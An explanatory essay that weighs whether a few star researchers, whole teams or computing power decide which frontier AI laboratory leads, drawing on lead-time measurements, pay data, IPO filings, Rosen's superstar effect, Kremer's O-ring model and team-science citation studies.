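# Star researchers and who leads in AI: do a few people decide?

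## What it would mean for a few researchers to decide who leads

A handful of companies train the world's most capable AI models, and they compete hard for the people who know how to do it. In most scientific fields, a small share of scientists produces a large share of the results, and AI companies pay some researchers many times what they pay their colleagues. Observers disagree about why one AI company is ahead of another. Some credit a few exceptional researchers, others credit whole teams and the organisations around them, and others credit computing power.

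A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In December 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). They are followed by Meta, SpaceX (which has absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI) and several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### How a frontier model comes about

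A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in trillions of words of text, repeatedly comparing the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word and shifting the weights slightly to improve the guess. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming, and the program adjusts the weights to make answers that earned good grades more likely. The total number of calculations used in training is called the model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, but labels the figure speculative.

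This final training run follows a long search that costs more than the run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, artificial training data and models it never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their R&D computing spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took roughly 23% of it at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often while people debug or wait for results.

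A laboratory's experiment compute is the computing power it spends on trying out ideas. Most of a researcher's work is deciding how to use it. Suppose one suspects that a different mix of training text would make the next model better at programming. She trains a few small models on each mix, at several sizes, and checks whether the new mix keeps its advantage as the models grow. Often it doesn't. If it does, she argues for including the change in the large training run. Her colleagues have dozens of other proposals for that run, which they have tested separately and which may interfere with one another. The laboratory can't try every combination at full size, so somebody has to judge which changes to include from small and noisy results. People in the field call skill at making these judgments "research taste".

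Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, covering the research cycle of a frontier laboratory. One is deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, which it gives as an example of a task that needs taste. Many others are quite different, such as watching a training run for faults, restoring it when something goes wrong, and keeping large clusters of chips healthy. This work matters because a good idea is useless if the run it goes into keeps crashing.

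When the search succeeds, the result is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same capability for less training compute. Measuring this requires a common scale of capability, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is one of the few that cover several years. It combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147.1. DeepSeek-V3.2, released less than five months later, scores 146.6, and Epoch AI estimates that it used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and a company can get part of such a saving by training on the output of another company's better model, so the example illustrates algorithmic progress but is a less reliable guide to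 its rate.

### Who leads, and by how much

Anthropic has the highest-scoring public model on the most widely used rankings, with OpenAI close behind. In its November 17 ranking, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis placed Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also top the Epoch index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

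The order depends on the test, though, and there may be no single leader when two laboratories are as close as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 very hard tasks from eleven fields, such as chip design, finance and law. OpenAI's model led with 19.3%, followed by Anthropic's with 16.4% and Google's best with 10.9%. Safety filters that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks lowered the top two scores. One generation earlier, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall Epoch index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

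A lead is easier to interpret in months than in points on an index. A laboratory's lead is the number of months a rival needs to match what the laboratory can do now. Nobody can observe that directly, because the rival hasn't done it yet, but analysts can measure how long ago the leader passed the rival's current level.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) made that calculation for models whose weights anyone can download, using an Artificial Analysis scale built for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

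Such figures need careful handling because they grow by a day every day until the rival's next release. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, but only 52 days when Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. The true gap may be wider, since some evidence suggests that the makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to the benchmarks.

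If 8 points correspond to four months, the two points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 correspond to about one month. This conversion is crude, but it fits the record of how long models stay in first place. GPT-4 led the Epoch index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 later leaders up to June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days. These periods look shorter because Epoch AI counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error.

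A laboratory can also keep first place by replacing its own leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company held first place for more than six months. Laboratories therefore lead for longer than individual models do, though still only briefly by the standards of most industries.

By Epoch AI's estimate, the best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, so a lead of a month or two now means a larger difference in score. These measurements include only released models. The leaders hold back stronger ones, including some that they consider too sensitive for the public, as Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August. The gap between their unreleased models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones.

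### Four claims inside one

People who say that a few researchers decide who leads in AI are usually making four claims at once. Each claim can be true even if the next is false, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all four.

The weakest claim is that researchers differ greatly in output. Counting papers, citations or successful changes to a model can establish this, but not why the counts differ. If a laboratory gives one project leader ten thousand chips and another a hundred, the first will have more to show at the end of the year. Most of a laboratory's research computing goes into the search rather than the final run, so the way managers divide it could produce large differences in output between people of equal ability, as could luck.

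A stronger claim is that the person causes the difference, so she would still do better than her colleagues if they had the same chips, assistants and problems to work on. That may well be true of some people. But it doesn't follow that the laboratory depends on them, because a colleague may be nearly as good, or other groups may be a few weeks away from the same idea.

To show that a laboratory depends on a researcher, one must also show that nobody can replace her quickly. Besides hiring someone else, the laboratory may be able to rely on colleagues who have learned what she knows, or copy the missing knowledge from a competitor. Denain and Wu describe several ways a company that has fallen behind can learn what works: following publications and rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves, training on its output, or simply hearing that something is possible and concentrating on it. They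 cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI is more sceptical about how far copying goes, because finding out which methods work takes time, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. It also points out that laboratories with more computing power copy from those with less, and that researchers move in both directions.

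The strongest claim is that losing or gaining a researcher can change which laboratory leads. This depends on the gap between laboratories as much as on the person. If a leading laboratory needs six months to fully replace a researcher, and its progress slows by a fraction *s* during that time, it falls back by 6 × *s* months relative to a rival that keeps its old pace. A laboratory with a one-month lead would lose first place if *s* were more than a sixth, and one with a three-month lead would lose it if *s* were more than half. With a lead as long as GPT-4's, the laboratory could stop work for all six months and still be ahead.

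If she joins the rival, the rival's gain adds to the laboratory's loss, so a change of a little over 8% on each side would be enough to wipe out a one-month lead. If her replacement is never quite as good, the slowdown is permanent. A laboratory that runs 2% slower would take about four years to lose one month, which is far longer than anyone in this industry has stayed in front. These calculations show how large *s* would have to be for one researcher to decide who leads, but they don't measure *s* for any real person.

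### With the person and without

Testing these claims means comparing a laboratory's progress with the person to its progress without them, after it has had time to find a replacement. Any vacancy causes some disruption, so a comparison based on the first few weeks would make almost everyone look indispensable. But the time allowed must also be limited, because a laboratory may lose its lead during a six-month search for a senior replacement.

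To measure how much the departures from Google mattered, we would have to compare Google in November 2026 with where it would have been had those researchers stayed, which nobody can observe. By August 2026 Google had lost its chief scientist and other prominent researchers, and Axios described its position as shakier. By late November it had released several Gemini 4 models. Kan and colleagues, whose firm had predicted Gemini's demise earlier in the year, wrote that they had been wrong, though they still placed Google clearly behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Google may not have needed the people who left. But they may also have shaped much of Gemini 4 before leaving, or Google might have been first had they stayed. Comparing Google before and after the departures can't show which of these is true.

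Comparing a lab before and after a researcher joins or leaves is especially unreliable in AI, because so much else changes at the same time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so its speed would probably have changed even if no employees had joined or left. Meta and SpaceX, which had both narrowed the gap by August, spent billions on talent, infrastructure and acquisitions at the same time. A new model takes first place every seven weeks or so, so a change at the top will follow almost any resignation within a few months, whether or not the two are related.

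Researchers therefore need a substitute for the missing comparison. They can follow similar groups that lost nobody over the same period. They can also study natural experiments, which are events outside their control, such as a sudden death, that let them tell cause from coincidence.

In one view, a few researchers determine who leads in AI because the best people are so much better at choosing what to try that a laboratory without them falls behind and can't soon catch up. In another, teams and organisations determine who leads because results come from many people working together, and a laboratory that works well can lose any one of them and carry on. In a third, computing power determines who leads because a laboratory with enough chips will find the ideas it needs, whoever works there.

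## The case that a few researchers decide

People who think a few researchers decide who leads in AI usually start by pointing out how few of these researchers there are. In Brookings' *Researchers United?* (early 2025), a venture capitalist recalls an accomplished AI technologist saying that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That figure is one unnamed person's impression, and the investor says the number of people has grown since, as AI research became more popular and open-source models spread. But the investor still thinks that very few people can push the frontier forward, and that losing staff is "potentially fatal" for an AI laboratory.

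The argument rests on a short supply of people who can do the work. Thousands of outsiders could do most of the jobs at a company like Airbnb, but an AI laboratory needs people who know in detail how the hardware works and can run clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They may need a doctorate's worth of training, which takes years, so the supply can't grow quickly when demand jumps.

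This would make the group indispensable without making any one member decisive. If 100 such people were spread evenly across the eight companies the investor mentions, each company would have about twelve, and one resignation would leave it with eleven. The essay's best example of their power is also collective. After OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, the staff threatened to leave en masse and got him back.

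A few people can decide who leads only if some of the twelve are much better than the rest, and the rest can't make up the difference by working harder or hiring help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar slogan, "Talent density beats talent mass." Contrary Research quotes it from November 2024, when Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and then deliberately slowed its hiring to protect quality. But talent density describes the whole staff, so a laboratory could have a high density without having any stars.

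### How one person could matter so much

The most common explanation is research taste. A laboratory has enough chips for only so many large experiments at a time, so a person who picks better ones gets more out of the same chips. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) argues that two "merely very good" researchers can't replace Noam Brown, a well-known researcher at OpenAI, if the job calls for deep intuition about what to try. In its example, a star learns something from three large experiments in ten, while a very good colleague learns from two. Adding colleagues helps little if they would all learn from the same two. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, because two people with different blind spots might together learn more than the star.

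Some researchers are also said to be good at what people in the field call "yolo runs" (from "you only live once"). Most people test ambitious changes one at a time, but in a yolo run the researcher combines many of them in one training run and relies on intuition that they will work together. Suppose a run combines ten changes, and each change a good researcher picks has an independent 90% chance of doing no harm. All ten will then work about 35% of the time. If a star's picks are each safe 98% of the time, her run works about 82% of the time, more than twice as often, although her judgement of any single change is only a little better.

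Those numbers are only an illustration, but they also show how easily luck can pass for this skill. The ordinary researcher in the example would succeed twice in a row about one time in eight, so among hundreds of ambitious researchers, quite a few would have an impressive record of bold runs by chance.

A star may also bring other good people along. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, sold his startup to Google in 2013, two of his graduate students moved there with him, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually left to join Anthropic. A laboratory that loses such a person may lose a whole group. But it's hard to say how much of this is due to one person's influence. One of Anthropic's founders said they left because they "really trusted each other and wanted to work together",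 which describes a team at least as well as a star and his followers.

Finally, researchers who change employers know the results of expensive experiments that their new colleagues haven't run, including which promising ideas failed. OpenAI's research computing bill was $5 billion in 2024, so a recruit who saved a rival 1% of a similar bill would save it $50 million. Companies take the loss of such knowledge seriously enough to sue. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in August 2026 that Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff. Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires.

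But knowing a result is different from having the taste to find it. Everyone who was in the meeting knows the result too, and it loses value as methods change. The old employer still has it after the researcher leaves. A rival that hires her for what she remembers can partly catch up with that employer, but it needs something more to get ahead.

### What companies tell their investors

Before a company first sells shares to the US public, it must describe the risks to its business in a Form S-1. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, Anthropic states that it is "highly dependent on the continued service of" its co-founders, senior management and "key technical employees", as quoted in Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful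 to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* that the company also called talent "one of our most important advantages". Anthropic wrote that keeping its "talent density" requires retaining exceptional people and recruiting more of them.

This is weak evidence, because a company has good legal reasons to list anything that might go wrong. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing cover risks, including Amodei's reputation, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also mentions its founders and managers in the same sentence as its technical staff, and warns separately that losing its culture as it grows could harm the business, which is closer to the view that organisations decide.

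The voting rules in the filing are a more serious commitment. Anthropic's seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, although a separate trust will choose most of the board. This gives a few people real power over decisions, but they could hold it without being better researchers than the people they employ.

SpaceX made a stronger statement in its S-1, which called Elon Musk the "driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success", according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). The company has no key-person insurance, which would pay it if it lost him. Musk runs SpaceX and is its chief technology officer, so this shows little about AI researchers. SOC Investment Group, an investor group, complained that SpaceX had been much less forthcoming about xAI's staff. According to Bloomberg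 Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the group objected that SpaceX left out Musk's own statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after a series of departures. The group thought those departures might be a reason to test whether xAI's assets had lost value.

### What researchers earn

Pay looks like better evidence, since companies put their own money behind it. The figures vary greatly in reliability.

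| Who | Pay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researchers | About $50,000 a year | Epoch AI's ballpark, from National Science Foundation data |
| Top 1% of AI researchers in universities | $392,000 a year (2015 dollars) | US Census Bureau records, via the Becker Friedman Institute |
| Top 1% of AI researchers in industry | $1.94 million a year (2015 dollars) | The same records |
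| Most researchers at frontier laboratories | Roughly $1 million a year | Epoch AI's ballpark, from OpenAI pay listed on the website Levels.fyi |
| Standout researchers, early 2025 | $5 million a year or more | The investor writing for Brookings |
| Superstars, 2026 | Over $30 million a year | Epoch AI's ballpark, from news reports |
| Meta's offers to OpenAI researchers, 2025 | $100 million packages | Alleged |

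The census figures are the most reliable, but they come from a study of 42,000 AI researchers over about two decades from 2001, so they mostly predate the current competition between laboratories. The $30 million figure matters most to the argument, but it comes from press reports. Epoch AI calls the Meta packages "alleged". Even a confirmed package wouldn't be a salary, because such offers can cover several years and consist largely of shares.

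Pay ranges from $50,000 for a university trainee to $30 million for a star at one of the richest companies in the world, a factor of 600. It is more useful to compare colleagues inside the laboratories, where Epoch AI thinks superstars earn more than ten times as much as most of the others. That gap tempts people to conclude that the stars must be ten times as good.

The census study gives a reason to doubt this. After 2001, the earnings of the top 1% in industry more than tripled, while those of the top academics rose by about 30%. Some of the best academics moved to companies, which may explain part of the difference. But researchers who moved permanently saw their earnings rise by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia, and changing employers doesn't make someone that much more able. After the move, they produced 65% fewer papers a year and more than six times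 as many patents, and their new employers could make more money from their work.

### Rosen's superstar effect

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay. This superstar effect occurs only when one person's work can reach a large market and a larger quantity of slightly worse work is a poor substitute for the best.

Suppose an AI company has a billion users, and a good researcher leading an important project can improve the product enough to earn ten cents more per user each year. The project brings in $100 million, and a researcher who is 5% better would bring in $105 million. If the company can always hire a good researcher for $1 million, it gains by hiring the better one at any salary below $6 million. Once several companies of this size are bidding for her, her pay will approach that limit, and she will earn almost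 six times as much for being 5% better. At a company with ten million users, the project would bring in only $1 million, so her advantage would be worth $50,000 and she would earn 5% more than her colleagues.

The second condition matters just as much. If the company could run as many projects as it liked, 21 good researchers would do the work of 20 who were 5% better, and no star could ask for more than $1.05 million. But each project needs chips, and hiring another person doesn't give the company more of them. A shortage of computing power therefore raises the pay of whoever uses it best. The star must also be rare, because a dozen people with the same 5% advantage would bid one another's pay down.

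Other occupations show the same pattern. In Epoch AI's comparison of wages, which uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4. Actors may well differ more in talent than drivers do, but an actor can also reach millions of people at once, while a driver can drive only one truck at a time. Usain Bolt won the 2012 Olympic 100 metres by 0.12 seconds, a little over 1%, and took nearly all the attention.

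This makes it impossible to infer ability from pay without knowing how much the work is worth. If an employer pays a star $30 million and her colleague $1 million, it must think she is worth $29 million more. If the colleague's work brings in $1 billion, the star need only be 3% better. If it brings in $100 million, she must be 29% better, and if it brings in $10 million, nearly four times as good. Outsiders don't know which case applies. The value of the work is also changing fast. Anthropic's yearly revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in the twelve months to September 2026. The company credits part of that rise to its staff's use of Claude, but even a researcher whose skills hadn't changed would have been worth far more to it at the end of the year than at the beginning.

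The stars may still be much better than other researchers. Epoch AI argues that superior ability only partly explains their pay, and a large gap in ability would raise pay further under the same two conditions.

### Racing, guessing and overpaying

Laboratories may also be paying for their position in a race. Many people in the industry believe that whoever first automates large parts of human work will win a prize worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. Even if the prize were worth only $10 trillion in total, raising the chance of winning it by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million. A laboratory that believed in the prize could therefore rationally make the offer attributed to Meta for a tiny improvement in its odds. If its rivals do the same, the odds stay roughly the same and the money goes to the researchers. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency trading,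 in which firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society.

Some of the money probably pays for things other than a researcher's own talent. Many stars manage teams, and Brown has described himself as a manager at OpenAI. A manager's pay partly reflects what the team does. A recruit's knowledge of trade secrets is also worth money, and its value may have little to do with how talented she is.

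Frontier laboratories may also misjudge how much researcher quality matters, according to Epoch AI, which notes that nobody has a good way to measure it. RE-Bench, a test from the evaluation group METR, uses small, isolated tasks, which are very unlike a project with millions of lines of code and many people to coordinate. Employers must therefore rely on reputation and on projects that many people worked on. When several companies bid for someone whose value none of them can measure, the winner will often be the one that overestimated it most, which economists call the winner's curse. The highest salaries are therefore also the most likely to be mistakes. Several of Meta's prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI.

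High pay shows that an employer expected a researcher to be worth at least that much, but the amount can be small compared with a laboratory's whole business. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $30 million in pay is less than a tenth of one percent of a year's revenue. Revenue isn't the same as research progress, but if losing a researcher slowed a laboratory's progress by a tenth of one percent, the laboratory would take more than 80 years to fall one month behind. That researcher could be well worth her salary and still have no visible effect on which laboratory leads.

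She could also be worth far more than she is paid. An employer only has to beat the next-best offer, and Axios reports that top researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to pursue their own approach. Someone who gets these may stay for much less money than a rival would offer. So a laboratory could pay the same $30 million salary to a researcher it would hardly miss or to one it needs to stay in first place.

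## The case that teams and organisations decide

The average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Across 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million US patents, teams grew in 170 of 171 science and engineering subfields, all 54 social science subfields and all 36 patent categories. Expensive equipment can't be the whole reason, because mathematicians need very little, yet the share of their papers written by teams still rose from 19% to 57%. According to *The Science of Collaboration*, 90% of science and engineering papers now have more than one author.

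Teams also now produce most of the influential work. In the 1950s, a solo author in science and engineering was more likely than a team to write one of the most cited papers. By about 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo author's to receive at least 1,000 citations. The average team paper received 2.1 times as many citations as the average solo paper, and self-citation explained only a little of this advantage. But the average team had more than three members, so team papers received fewer citations per person.

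Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that newcomers have to learn what others already know before they can add to it. As that knowledge grows, they must either study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists need one another to finish anything. In a frontier laboratory, someone who designs grading schemes for programming tasks may not know how to get a faulty cluster of chips running again. If Jones is right, even a very gifted person can do less alone as her field advances.

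AI might eventually reduce the need for large teams. According to *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible* (2026), papers with the highest possible score for AI-assisted writing had teams about 21% smaller than papers with the lowest, other things being equal. The difference was 38% in the Nature group's journals, but that estimate is less certain. Researchers with few co-authors may simply use AI more when they write, however.

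### From eight authors to 3,295

Almost all of today's language models use a design called the transformer, which eight people introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A footnote in the paper lists what each of them did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed building the model around self-attention, a mechanism that relates each word to the other words in the text. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first versions, and Noam Shazeer proposed several of the main mathematical components. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tested many variants, while Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez wrote much of the new software that sped up the experiments. Uszkoreit therefore depended on others to make his idea work, although eight is a small enough number that people who think stars decide can also cite this paper.

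Eight years later, Google credited the report on its Gemini 2.5 models to the "Gemini Team". The report listed 3,295 authors, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. That is about 400 times as many as the transformer paper had.

Author lists on ordinary AI papers have grown much more slowly. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that an index of collaboration, based on authors per paper, rose from 2.5 in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024. Papers with only academic authors had about four authors in 2021 and five in 2025, according to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026). The longest lists tend to come from projects with a lot of engineering or data work. One paper on a large multilingual text collection had 54 authors, and another on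 a set of language benchmarks had 77. A frontier model needs both kinds of work on a far larger scale, which probably explains much of the gap between five authors and 3,295.

The same growth appears within a single family of models. In *Constructing BERT Models*, Cao and Li (2026) examined 4,208 papers related to BERT, an influential language model from 2018, and its descendants. Later generations came from larger and more experienced teams, although some of these differences faded once the analysis accounted for factors such as the year and place of publication. The later models also received fewer citations, especially over the long term, so the larger teams were often refining an idea for which others were already famous.

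### Why one weak link can matter more than one star

Some products lose most of their value if any one step goes wrong. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, turned this into a model of production. A worker's skill, *q*, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when she does her task. If each of *n* tasks needs one worker, and we leave out machinery, then output per worker is

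output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is what each worker would produce if nobody made any mistakes.

Suppose a project has ten tasks, each done by a different person with a skill of 0.95. The project then produces 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, of its full value. If one person's skill is only 0.5, the figure drops to about 0.32, which nearly halves the output. If one person is perfect, it rises only to 0.63, a gain of about 5%.

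The same multiplication favours the star in a yolo run, but only because she chooses all ten changes herself. If ten people choose one change each, her better judgement improves only one of the ten factors. So a star's advantage depends heavily on whether the laboratory lets one person make many of the decisions or spreads them across specialists.

To apply the model to a departure, suppose output stands for a laboratory's pace of progress, and someone with a skill of 0.95 leaves the ten-task project. If her replacement has a skill below about 0.79, progress slows by more than a sixth, enough to use up a one-month lead in six months. This applies to all ten people, including whoever keeps the chips running. The laboratory can safely lose any one of them if it finds a reasonably good replacement, and its managers may do more for its lead by improving the weakest work on the project than by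 hiring a star.

Skilled people are also worth more when they work with other skilled people. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose a laboratory can replace one of its ten workers, whose skill is 0.8, with someone whose skill is 0.95. If the other nine are at 0.95, the project's value rises by about 0.095 (as a share of B). If the other nine are at 0.8, it rises by only 0.020. The stronger laboratory gains almost five times as much from the same recruit, so it can outbid the weaker one. Kremer shows that this kind of competition leads each firm to hire people of similar skill.

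This could give one laboratory a large advantage even if it has no stars. Ten people at 0.95 produce 5.6 times as much as ten people at 0.8, although each of them is only 19% better. In Kremer's model their pay differs by the same factor if we leave out machinery, so even very high pay might mostly reflect the quality of a researcher's colleagues. Amodei's remark about talent density fits this model well.

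But the basic model can't explain the large pay gaps inside a laboratory. It implies that everyone at a firm has the same skill, so they should all earn the same. Another version of Kremer's model fits better. In it, workers do their tasks in sequence, and a mistake ruins all the work done before it. The best people therefore belong at the end, where a mistake ruins the most work. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would paint the face and hands. In a laboratory, the people at the end might be the few who decide what goes into the final training run.

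The bigger problem is that skill in this model can't go above 1. A worker can avoid mistakes, but she can't have an idea that makes the whole project worth ten times as much. Avoiding mistakes matters most in something like a large training run, where one serious fault can spoil everybody's work. But when ten people each look for a new idea and the laboratory uses only the best result, nine failures do little harm, and the strongest person matters most. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* applies a similar distinction to whole economies and finds that weak links matter where inputs are complements, while a superstar effect appears where buyers can easily substitute one product for another. A frontier laboratory does both kinds of work, so we can't tell from the formula alone how much it depends on its best people.

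### Do strong or weak members set a team's results?

Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, compared the citation impact of teams with that of their members across more than 20 million papers and several million patents. They estimated each person's usual impact from work done alone and with different partners. A team's impact was typically close to the harmonic average of its members' individual impact scores, which is nearer to the lower scores than an ordinary average is.

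If one member of a pair scores 10 and the other 90, the ordinary average is 50, but the harmonic average is only 18. Doubling the stronger member's score to 180 raises the harmonic average to just 18.9, while doubling the weaker member's score to 20 raises it to almost 33. Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that teams had less of an advantage when their members' scores were further apart, and that people tended to team up with others of similar impact, much as Kremer's model predicts.

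This is probably the best statistical evidence for the weak-link view, but it has limits. Citations measure how much attention a finished paper receives, and a star may give a junior colleague a modest project to learn on. The pattern could also differ in a team of hundreds, where a manager can move a weak member to a less important task.

### Managers, designers and firms

Computer games resemble AI models in some ways, since both need inventive people, a lot of software and someone to manage the project. Games also have detailed credits. Mollick (2011), in *People and Process, Suits and Innovators*, used the credits of 854 PC games, which brought in about $4 billion, to estimate how much of the variation in revenue came from people and how much from firms. He could separate the two because designers and producers worked in different combinations and often changed employers. In this industry,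 designers invent the game and guide its development, while producers manage the budget, the schedule and the team.

Producers accounted for 22.3% of the variation in revenue, designers for 7.4% and firms for 21.3%, after adjusting for differences such as team size, genre and year. Everything else, including luck and the work of programmers and artists, accounted for the other half or so. The designers' share was only marginally significant, which is surprising in an industry that sells new ideas.

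This result supports both sides. The firm's share is large, but individual producers' share is about as large, even though the average core team had more than fifty people. Mollick contrasts this with Bertrand and Schoar's 2003 finding that top executives explain less than 5% of the variation in performance among large companies. Individuals matter in his data, but the ones who matter most work in middle management. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Middle Managers May Be the Most Important People in Your Company*, he says their influence comes partly from choosing which ideas receive resources. That sounds a lot like research taste, although a producer also has to get dozens of people to carry out the idea.

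To check whether companies had given their best producers the most promising games, Mollick repeated the analysis with only people who had changed employers, since a new employer knows less about whom to favour. The producers' share rose slightly, to 24.1%, while the firms' share fell to 15.5%. He suggests that part of the firms' original share came from teams learning together, a form of team-specific capital (value that exists only while particular people work together). When he instead stopped adjusting for genre and publisher, which companies partly choose, the firms' share rose to 31%.

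These percentages measure how much games differ because of who made them, not how much each job matters. If every studio tested its games equally well, testing would explain none of the variation, though skipping it would ruin any of them. Likewise, frontier laboratories could all depend heavily on good organisation, but if they were all equally well organised, organisation wouldn't explain which one leads. The games industry also needed little capital and was easy to enter, so individuals may have mattered more there than they do in a company that spends billions on chips.

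### What a long author list leaves out

People who think a few researchers decide can reasonably object that author counts show how many people took part, but not who made the choices the model depended on. A list of 3,295 names would look the same whether ten people made the important decisions and the rest carried them out, or hundreds of small decisions mattered equally. The order of the names may not help either. The AI researcher David Ha noticed that the first initials of the first 43 names on the Gemini report contain a hidden message, so Google can't have ranked those names by contribution alone.

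They can also point to evidence that small teams produce more of the work that changes a field's direction. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They used a disruption index that looks at the later papers citing a given paper or its references:

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

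Here N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both, and N_R is the number that cite only its references. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper without citing the work it builds on, while a score near −1 means that they cite both, as they would for a paper that develops an existing idea.

Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were 72% more likely than average to write a paper among the 5% most disruptive, while teams of ten were 72% less likely. The pattern held when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so the kind of person who prefers small teams doesn't fully explain it. But the finding is weakest in the fields closest to AI, computer science and engineering, which were consistent exceptions. Wu and colleagues note that their database of papers covered only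 journals, while these fields publish mostly at conferences.

It may also be partly an artefact of the index. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) points out that larger teams cite more references, which automatically lowers the score. Suppose 100 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and one of its references, and 80 cite only the references. The score is (100 − 20)/200, or 0.4. If the same paper had a longer reference list, 30 of those 100 papers might also cite one of the extra references, and another 300 papers might cite only the extra references. The score would then fall to (70 − 50)/500, or 0.04, although the paper's idea hadn't changed.

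Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size instead of falling. It also rose on a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time, from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index is much better at distinguishing prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones. But heavily cited papers usually score well on it, and larger teams receive more citations, so it may partly measure fame. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive.

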